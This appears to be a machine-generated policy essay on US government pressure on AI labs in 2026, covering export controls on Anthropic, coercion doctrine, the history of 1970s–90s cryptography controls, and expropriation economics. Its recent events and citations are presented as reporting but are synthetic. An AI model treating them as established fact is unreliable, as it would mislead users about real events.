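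Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to be led by Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, who oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. But its leaders warned AI companies that week that they would not accept late reports of incidents, weak repairs or "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

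The Pentagon's Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is building the system through which labs will report breaches and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that, in an interview the day after the meeting, he vowed to use a range of executive powers, including export controls, against labs that did not cooperate. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he gave Anthropic as an example. He said that the company declined to withdraw a model whose safeguards had been bypassed, and that the government imposed export controls less than two hours later.

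Other accounts of the June episode agree that a request came before the order. In *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), administration officials describe a day of tense calls in which the treasury secretary and other senior officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its new model voluntarily. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes another official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the administration's concerns. Anthropic thought the evidence it had seen did not justify a recall. Other labs could now see that refusing a request might lead to an order the same day.

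### When a request becomes coercion

American courts have drawn the line between asking and coercing mainly in free speech cases. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, though it could not ban a book or punish anyone itself. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done about the lists. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, because people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them.

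The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had privately told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing its violations of insurance law if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress its speech. A request becomes coercion when a reasonable person would understand it, in context, as a threat of adverse government action.

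Courts commonly consider four things in deciding this, none of which is decisive on its own.

| What courts consider | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography pause |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | OpenAI called it a request; the exact words are not public | Reports call it a request; the exact words are not public |
| The government's power over the company | Commerce had blocked a rival's models two weeks earlier | The NSA does not regulate labs, but Commerce can control exports |
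| Whether the company felt threatened | Altman called the result "bad news" but did not report a threat | Altman accepts the government's role; the joint statement defends the research |
| Any mention of consequences | None known | None known in the request; Michael threatened export controls in October |

The request to OpenAI looks more coercive because officials had just punished a competitor, Anthropic, for refusing a similar one. But a court would want evidence that officials linked the request to that punishment, such as a note of a call in which someone mentioned Anthropic. OpenAI would also have to show that the request suppressed speech. Delaying the sale of a software service may not qualify, even if the software produces text.

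The cryptographers have a stronger claim to protection, because a paper describing a mathematical weakness is clearly speech, although running the experiments behind it may not be. But the evidence of a threat is weaker. Michael was talking about cooperation in general, and Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves reported the weaknesses. Google's pause came after his interview, but the timing alone does not show that the interview caused it.

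The NSA's proposals could change this assessment. If the agency sent the labs a list of research topics that required clearances, and officials hinted that Commerce would restrict any lab that ignored the list, the situation would closely resemble *Bantam Books*. An agency that cannot ban the work would be relying on another agency's power to punish.

Labs have little reason to bring such a case while they depend on the government's goodwill. Their customers and outside researchers could sue, but would have to prove that the request caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed federal officials for the removal of social media posts could not prove this, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing the posts. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 earlier would have better evidence, since Altman publicly attributed the delay to the government.

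### Licensing in all but name

A licensing system normally requires permission before someone acts, lets officials refuse it and punishes those who go ahead without it. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has built such a system piece by piece, with officials setting the standards, influencing who gets early access and deciding when the public may have a model. OpenAI waited for a "green light". If VandeHei is right, other labs asked for one and officials refused. What happened to Anthropic in June served as the penalty.

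The main difference from a licence is that a lab can still legally release a model without asking, and nobody knows how often the government would respond. For a lab, that uncertainty can be worse than a licence. A voluntary system does not have to offer the clear rules, prompt decisions and appeals that courts expect when a licence restricts speech. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism, for example that an administration could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the other party's.

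Supporters of the informal system can point to its speed. GPT-5.6 reached the public after twelve days, whereas an ordinary major regulation can take eight months in review and public comment alone. Confidentiality was also useful in the cryptography case. The labs reported their progress in the summer and it stayed secret for months, so officials could prepare guidance before criminals learned that some widely used encryption was weaker than expected. A public hearing in August would have alerted attackers before defenders had anything to install. Clayton responded to the joint statement by calling such cooperation essential to national security.

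This is a good argument for keeping the findings and the benchmark secret, but not the procedure. The government could publish who makes each decision, how long a review may last and how a lab can object, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. The two sides disagree less about the need to act quickly than they appear to, because the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to grant that power openly and let courts review its use.

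## What happened when states tried to control cryptography

Between 1977 and 2000 the US government used requests, threats, secrecy orders and export licences to slow the spread of strong cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages. It used much the same tools on AI labs in 2026. The government never stopped researchers from publishing inside the United States, but it kept strong encryption out of most exported software for part of the 1990s. The weakened versions that companies shipped instead were still putting websites at risk in 2015.

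### An idea found twice

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s, two people had to share a key before they could communicate privately, often by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removed that need. In the version that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published in 1976, two strangers can agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show the method:

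1. Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5.
2. Alice secretly picks 6. She calculates 5⁶ = 15,625, divides it by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8.
3. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends Alice the remainder, 19.
4. Alice calculates 19⁶ and Bob calculates 8¹⁵. When they divide by 23, both get a remainder of 2.

Alice and Bob now share the number 2, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper would have to work backwards from 8 or 19 to a secret number. That is easy with 23, but nobody knew how to do it in a reasonable time with a number hundreds of digits long.

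James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already shown in 1970 that such a system was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the one described above in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until December 1997, but outsiders found both methods independently. Diffie and Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in 1977.

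Intelligence agencies keep secrets about as strictly as anyone can, and GCHQ's secrecy gave it a lead of two to four years. The agency made little use of the methods in that time, so it gained almost nothing from the lead.

### A letter about arms law

The NSA objected to open research because foreign governments might adopt ciphers it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they had. It also worried about American codes, because new theory could shorten the life of US encoding machines. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that some of the machines still in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

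In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference on related work. He warned that publishing such papers might break US law, which treated cryptographic devices and technical data about them as munitions that needed an export licence. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

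According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, the university's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought publication was legal. By Hellman's account, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him. Two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers in October. On Schwartz's advice, they stood on the stage while Hellman, who had tenure, spoke for them, and the government took no action.

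Hellman had earlier tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which subjects to stay away from, but its staff would not tell him. Labs face the same difficulty with Executive Order 14409, because its threshold is classified.

The Justice Department privately agreed with much of the researchers' case. In May 1978 its Office of Legal Counsel told the president's science adviser that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they required private researchers to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas. The office thought a review system with precise rules and proper safeguards might be lawful. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the department never released the opinion, and a subcommittee made it public nearly two years later. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, disagreed with the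 opinion and told Congress that people hire lawyers for "opinions that will support the positions you have taken".

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on patent applications for two inventions by people outside government. One was a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and the other was a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations designed by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle.

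Davida learned of his order by telephone, with several students in the room. He was supposed to name everyone who had seen the work, but the department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it. The university protested, newspapers across the country reported the story, and the patent office lifted the order on 15 June, eight weeks after issuing it. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print.

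Nicolai's case divided the NSA. A declassified document, quoted in a reader comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), records that the agency's research and communications security branches opposed an order. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, argued that so many similar systems were public that "it is too late to try to close the door". The branch that intercepted foreign messages wanted the order, and Inman decided to "err on the side of national security". Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the order ended in October.

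The Army rejected the inventors' claim for $2.5 million in compensation because the order had ended before the patent was ready to issue, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). The inventors did get publicity, and Inman complained that their public relations people were using the order as proof that the scrambler was worth buying.

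No court ruled on either order. Press coverage got them lifted, which might have taken years on appeal. It also led the NSA to require a board of senior staff to agree before the agency asked for an order. By 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old.

### Research money and voluntary review

Inman also wanted a law that would treat cryptography somewhat as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear research. According to an internal NSA history, his bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

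The NSA had more success with research grants. In April 1977 two of its officials told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the country's basic research, that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive for research, but it agreed to send the NSA relevant grant proposals for technical comment. One was Rivest's, for a grant that helped pay for the work that led to RSA. According to the NSA history, the proposal's wording was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

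In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his next proposal, because the NSA wanted to pay for them itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared that his results would be classified. The NSF gave him a grant that December, but with a condition. If any results might need classification, he had to withhold them for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT objected to that wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest.

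The most peaceful arrangement came from a group of nine people, mostly mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, but also including the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review of papers. Instead, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. An author who disagreed with changes the agency requested could go to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors did not have to take part or make any changes. Davida cast the only vote against the plan, partly because he thought it might be a step towards compulsion.

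By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, both of which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein argues that this could work in cryptography, but not in most other fields, because there were only a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject. The NSA was not satisfied, because it feared that a breakthrough paper would get past the system. It could not have prevented this if the author chose not to submit the paper.

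The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it fell apart because cryptography gained more uses, which brought in people with products to sell. The system probably did little harm, but it cannot have kept much from foreign governments either, since only two of 46 papers raised a concern.

### Shorter keys

The NSA could also influence how strong a widely used cipher was. An attacker who has no better method must try every possible key, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys. In the mid-1970s the government was adopting a cipher designed by IBM as the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses would use. The NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56:

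2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁵⁶ = 2⁸ = 256

The compromise therefore left 256 times fewer keys to search. In 1979 Inman denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it, which Corrigan-Gibbs calls misleading in light of documents declassified later. Inman has since said that the NSA wanted encryption strong enough to protect companies from competitors, but not from a country that made a serious effort to break it. By 1998 the standard no longer kept out even a determined private attacker. That year digital rights campaigners built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

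Export rules led to much shorter keys. From 1992 officials quickly approved mass-market software for export if its keys were at most 40 bits long, which allow 65,536 times fewer possibilities than 56-bit keys. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its early web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines.

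### A free program and two lawsuits

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote an encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) and gave it away. Others posted it on the internet, and people abroad soon had copies. Customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry in 1993 into whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason.

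PGP kept spreading throughout the investigation, which also made it famous. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's entire source code as a book, because officials were not stopping exports of printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software. In another case, the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but refused him a licence for a disk containing code from the same book.

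Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. As Lawfare recounts, he had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department had denied him permission to share its source code or an academic paper about it. A trial judge held that source code is speech, and in May 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full appeals court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place.

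Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his computer law course. A trial judge ruled against him because a program mainly does things and only incidentally expresses ideas. In April 2000 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also accepted that what code does matters, and that a national security interest could outweigh the programmer's right. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the relaxed export rules.

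No final ruling struck down the export controls, so the lawsuits mattered more as pressure on the government than as legal precedent. Courts are still cautious about treating code as speech. In February 2026 another federal appeals court affirmed that code can be protected speech but ruled against a company that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, because the company had not shown that its code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). The EFF, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, now uses the same code-as-speech argument against limits on AI models. That argument is strongest for published training code, the closest equivalent of what Bernstein and Junger wrote.

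### The Clipper chip

By 1993 officials had accepted that Americans would use strong encryption, and the Clinton administration proposed a version that the police could decrypt. The NSA designed a telephone chip called Clipper, which used a secret cipher with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key built into every chip. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could collect both halves and decrypt the call.

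For this to work, each chip had to start a call by sending extra data that contained the key for that conversation, encrypted so that only the holders of the chip's own key could read it. The receiving chip decrypted nothing until it had checked a 16-bit checksum in this data, which was meant to prove the data was genuine.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so random data would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. Blaze's test equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find false data that a receiving chip would accept. Two users could then communicate using the NSA's strong cipher, and investigators with both halves of the key could not read their messages. Defenders of the chip pointed out that few people would wait 42 minutes to start a phone call, but the delay mattered much less for e-mail or stored files.

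Clipper's larger problem was that it was voluntary and offered customers little. Criminals could buy something else, and foreign companies had no reason to buy phones whose keys the US government held. Few people outside government bought the phones, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

### The controls loosen

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use products. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build systems that let investigators recover keys. In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of the remaining limits. After a single technical review, a company could sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad. Programmers could post public source code if they told the government where it was.

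Online shopping needed strong encryption, foreign companies were selling it, and more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. Bernstein had won before the appeals panel eight months earlier. It is hard to say which of these pressures was decisive, though the commercial argument was older than the lawsuits and had far more money behind it.

### FREAK and Logjam

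Software companies left the weak export ciphers in place in 2000, and web servers kept supporting them so that old browsers could still connect. Administrators then forgot about them. In 2015 researchers found two ways to use the ciphers to attack modern browsers.

In March, the researchers published an attack they named FREAK. It required an attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network. The attacker changed the browser's opening message so that it requested export-grade RSA, and a server that still supported this sent back a 512-bit key. Browsers should have rejected a key they had not requested, but a bug made several popular ones accept it. Breaking a 512-bit RSA key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same weak key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many visitors.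 About a third of the secure websites that the researchers scanned were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site.

Logjam followed in May and needed no browser bug. It attacked an export version of the method Alice and Bob used above, with a number only 512 bits long in place of their 23. Most vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After about a week of calculations on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

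The people at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the export rules were never meant to affect. A weakness that a government puts into exported products can therefore remain fifteen years after the policy ends and put its own citizens at risk.

### What the controls achieved

The controls barely delayed research. In the 1978 cases, the longest interruption to an outside inventor's work was about six months, and Hellman's conference went ahead on schedule.

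Their effect on products was larger but hard to measure. American software sold abroad had weak encryption from around 1995, when the commercial web arrived, until 2000, so a reasonable upper estimate of the delay for foreign users is about five years. The true figure is probably lower, because foreigners could get PGP and some bought encryption from local companies.

No law stopped Americans from using strong encryption at home, but few did before the web. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people adopted the new systems much more slowly than he had expected, because "there was no demand" outside governments. This suggests that low demand did more than the export controls to preserve the NSA's access to foreign messages. Americans' use of encryption is only a rough guide to what foreigners would have done without the controls, though, because some companies sold the weak export version at home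 too rather than maintain two products.

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell whether the controls did more good than harm, because the NSA doesn't publish a list of the foreign messages it read thanks to weak keys. The harms are easier to see, and include years of weak protection for foreign customers, the three-year investigation of Zimmermann, and the repairs of 2015. Inman has changed his mind. He said he would now ask how quickly researchers could make strong systems available to protect private information, and he cited the theft of some of the F-35 fighter jet's designs. The theft shows that poor security at private companies can harm national defence, but it doesn't show that the old controls were responsible.

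Controlling a model that finds zero-days might not be a mistake, even if controlling encryption was. Encryption spread despite the controls, and the main effect was to protect people's messages. The spread of a model with offensive cyber capability helps attackers as well as defenders.

### Encryption and a frontier model compared

| | Encryption, 1977–2000 | Frontier model, 2026 | Does the precedent hold? |
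|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reproduction | One good programmer and a published paper | A huge number of chips, plus data and skilled staff | No |
| Number of holders | Anyone who had the paper or program | A handful of labs, with others months behind | Not at first |
| Ease of copying | Trivial, even in print | Easy for anyone who gets the file, but running it takes costly chips | Only once the weights are out |
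| Commercial demand | Slight at first, very large by the late 1990s | Very large already | Yes, for the late 1990s |
| State's own superior version | Yes | No | No |

After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, about 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report. Each of them could then build the system, so the government had no single person or company to stop. In June 2026, by contrast, the Commerce Department got two models taken offline worldwide in one evening with a single letter to Anthropic.

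That advantage lasts only until other developers catch up. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers choose freely between models and may care more about price than most companies do. But it shows how quickly users can move to models that an American order cannot switch off.

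Once Zimmermann's PGP program was on the internet, the government could not get it back, and the same would be true of leaked weights. A closed model is much easier to control in practice, because customers use it without ever receiving it and its developer can turn it off. But export law fits such a service badly, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out. The government therefore had a better legal case against PGP than against Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was the one it could stop.

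The cryptographic weaknesses behind the 2026 research pause are more like RSA than like an AI model, because they are ideas. A rival who finds the same mathematics doesn't need to copy anyone's files.

American exports of cryptographic devices came to $1.8 million in fiscal 1979, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. Few companies cared about the export rules then, and the rules survived for years. They gave way within about five years of the web creating a mass market for cryptography. Frontier models had hundreds of millions of users before anyone tried to restrict them, and the order against Anthropic lasted only eighteen days, so the late 1990s are the better guide to controls on these models.

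A lab can, however, sell most customers a model with its hacking skills blocked, much as Netscape sold foreigners a browser with short encryption keys. The short keys made every foreign user less safe, but a blocked model still works well for most people and mainly hurts defenders who need the blocked skills. This restriction should therefore be easier to sustain than the one on encryption.

The NSA built its own ciphers and thought them better than anything on the market, while GCHQ had public-key methods before the public did. Neither agency needed Hellman's work, so they would have lost nothing by suppressing it. In 2026, by contrast, the NSA was using a model that Anthropic had trained, and no government agency could have built a replacement. If a government stopped a lab from selling its models, it would also cut off the money for the next one, which its own agencies would want.

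## How the prospect of requisition changes what labs do

If labs expect a government to take their models, they may develop fewer of them, even if it never takes any. Economists call this kind of threat expropriation risk, the risk that a state will take private property, and have studied it mostly in mines, oil fields and farmland. Applied to AI, the argument is that state control makes a very capable model worth less to the lab that trained it. A lab that expects such control therefore trains less, hides what its models can do, moves abroad, or releases models early, before officials can step in.

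The events of 2026 support the first half of this argument much better than the second. Labs and investors took state control seriously after the Pentagon's ultimatum in February and the export order in June. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept building models and stayed in the United States, and OpenAI delayed a release when officials asked. It is much harder to establish whether any lab hid anything.

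### What labs expect

*Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 forecast on the forum LessWrong, describes plausible futures in which the US government has significant control over AI for national security but owns little or none of the labs. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic moved the question of nationalization from specialist circles into public view.

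In October Anthropic named nationalisation as a risk in its prospectus, the document in which a US company selling shares to the public must describe the serious risks to its business. Risks take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) groups possible nationalisation with the Pentagon dispute as political risks. The company warns that this dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra contractual protection. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warns of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. Lawyers put remote dangers into a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so these passages show only that Anthropic thought heavy state action possible.

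### What control costs a lab

The best models would lose the most value. The day after the June order, Duprey (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Biggest Competitive Advantage Just Became a Huge Liability* that breakthroughs "may become less valuable than investors assume" if crossing a capability threshold triggers restrictions.

A modest threat of state control can deter a lab from training a model if it expects a thin profit margin, while hardly affecting a very profitable lab. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and will earn $12 billion if the state leaves it alone, but only $2 billion under state control. If *p* is the chance of control, the lab expects to earn 12 − 10*p* billion dollars, which covers the training cost as long as *p* is below 70%. If the model would earn only $6 billion when left alone, the lab expects 6 − 4*p*, and training loses money once *p* passes 25%. Compensation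 would reduce the loss, but a lab would probably get nothing for a short ban and might wait a decade for a large award.

Anthropic raised money at a much higher valuation after its February dispute with the Pentagon. Kalkine's *Anthropic Under Pressure* reports that the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion weeks before the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. In late May it raised $65 billion at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). During its lawsuit, Anthropic had said that government retaliation could cost it billions of dollars (MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*). The higher valuation does not rule out such losses, since fast sales growth could outweigh them, and nobody knows what investors would have paid without the dispute.

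The June order was a more direct test, since it took the company's best product off the market. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before and after the order. The median forecast of Anthropic's value 90 days after going public stayed near $1.1 trillion. The pessimistic forecast, which FutureSearch gave a one-in-ten chance of being too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the median date in the June forecast. These valuations come from one forecaster's model, not a market, but the pattern is plausible because investors had learned that the government could switch off a lab's best product, which made bad outcomes worse without changing the most likely one.

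### Spending on new models

Economic research supports the general claim that people invest less in property they may lose. *Hazards of Expropriation* (Jacoby, Li and Rozelle, 2002) studied Chinese villages where officials periodically reassigned farmland. Farmers put less organic fertiliser, which improves soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. However, the paper calculated that guaranteeing farmers their land would have brought only minimal gains.

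Bohn and Deacon (2000), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, compared countries and found that insecure ownership was associated with slower oil extraction but also with less forest. Oil companies must spend heavily before they earn anything, so the risk of losing their property discourages drilling, while loggers can respond to that risk by cutting and selling quickly. Training a new model resembles drilling because the spending comes first, and releasing a finished one resembles logging because it can bring in money quickly. The prospect of requisition could therefore make a lab train less and release sooner.

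A model pays for itself faster than an oil field does. If the state has a 10% chance of seizing an asset in any given year, an owner who needs twenty years to recover the cost has an 88% chance of losing the asset before then (1 − 0.9²⁰). For a lab that recovers its training cost in one year, the chance is 10%. Data centres take longer to pay for themselves, so the threat of requisition should affect their construction more than it affects model training.

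The state also has more reason to treat a lab well than a mining company, because a government that seizes a frontier model still needs the lab to build the next one. A mining company can set terms before it digs but has little leverage once the mine exists and cannot move, a position the economist Raymond Vernon called an "obsolescing bargain".

Anthropic's finances in October show no sign that it was scaling back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz mostly blames stronger competition and customers' complaints about its models. Competition also explains why a lab keeps spending under threat of requisition, since a lab that trained less to avoid state control would lose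 much of its value anyway. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

Labs plan data centres years ahead, so spending in 2026 partly reflects decisions from before February. If the threat of requisition reduces investment, the evidence would appear in contracts labs sign from 2027.

### Leaving the country

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* makes a strong case that relocation is not a realistic threat. Moving a lab's own AI chips abroad counts as an export, so the government could forbid it without asking Congress. It could also use IEEPA, the main sanctions law, to block the foreign transactions that a move would require. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier lab would need to move millions.

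A lab that left its chips behind would have to find new ones, and the US government could threaten any manufacturer that sold to it. Most large banks would refuse its business because they need access to the United States. A few researchers could leave with what they remember, but Redwood Research doubts this would be enough to compete.

A lab could still move part of its business gradually, by building its next data centres in other countries. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends this as protection against seizure. But the government of each host country could then seize the servers there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* gives no sign that the company plans to leave the United States. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware and applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq in New York.

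### Staff

The risk of losing staff depends on whether a lab resists or gives in. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to train the refusals out of a model. In this scenario, the engineers deliver the model but take twice as long as usual. Three or four key people leave within a month, and the company has to reorganise its research teams. Investors become nervous, lenders stop lending, and the government has to rescue the company, which it now controls but which no longer builds the best models.

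This is a thought experiment, though parts of it are based on experience. Researchers move easily between labs, and many are already rich enough to turn down money. Meta offered some recruits tens of millions of dollars but, according to jhallard in early 2026, had still not caught up with the leading labs.

Refusing the Pentagon's demand seems to have helped Anthropic hire. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's fights with the government improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to recruit. That fits jhallard's view that many researchers care about a lab's principles, but it doesn't show what they would do if their own lab gave in. OpenAI agreed at the end of February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network and later built GPT-6 Astra, so cooperation alone does not ruin a lab. Forced retraining might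 do more damage, but no government has tried it.

### Releasing sooner or later

A lab that fears seizure could publish its model's weights, which no government could take out of circulation. Publishing would also give away the product the lab was trying to protect, so it makes sense only for a lab that expects to lose the model anyway. A lab gives up less if it keeps the weights private and releases the model to customers early. This brings in revenue before officials act and gives customers a reason to complain if the model disappears.

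Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review, before the agencies had set up the process. Anthropic says it had spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups, so it probably wasn't rushing the release to avoid official attention.

After the June order, labs were under pressure to delay releases. The cloud analyst David Linthicum predicted a "chilling effect" and said OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). OpenAI did limit GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, told Politico that the administration had caused "an almost complete moratorium on new releases", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).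 By 8 July, however, Fable 5 was back on sale and OpenAI had approval for a full launch.

### Whether to report a dangerous ability

Governments should worry most about labs hiding a capability, because officials cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. Suppose a lab discovers that an unreleased model can break into a common industrial control system. The lab expects a 30% chance that reporting this would lead to restrictions costing it $2 billion. If it says nothing, it expects a 10% chance that officials will find out, in which case harsher restrictions and lost trust would cost it $3 billion.

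| Choice | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 30% | $2 billion | $600 million |
| Stay silent | 10% | $3 billion | $300 million |
| Stay silent when discovery is likelier | 30% | $3 billion | $900 million |

If a lab would lose $600 million by reporting and $3 billion if it stayed silent and was discovered, and it cares only about expected losses, it will report only when the chance of discovery is above 20%, since 20% of $3 billion is $600 million.

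The government could also increase the lab's loss from being caught or make reporting safer. With a 10% chance of discovery, that loss would have to exceed $6 billion before reporting became the cheaper choice, and a penalty that large would also encourage the lab to hide things better. If a report led to restrictions less than 15% of the time, its expected cost would fall below the $300 million cost of silence. Publishing clear criteria for restrictions might achieve this at little expense.

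*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, calls for raising the chance of discovery through mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, with legal protection for employees who speak up. Protecting employees could be very effective in a large company. If 50 people know about a model's offensive cyber capability and each has an independent 0.5% chance of telling officials, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, which is already enough to make the lab report the capability.

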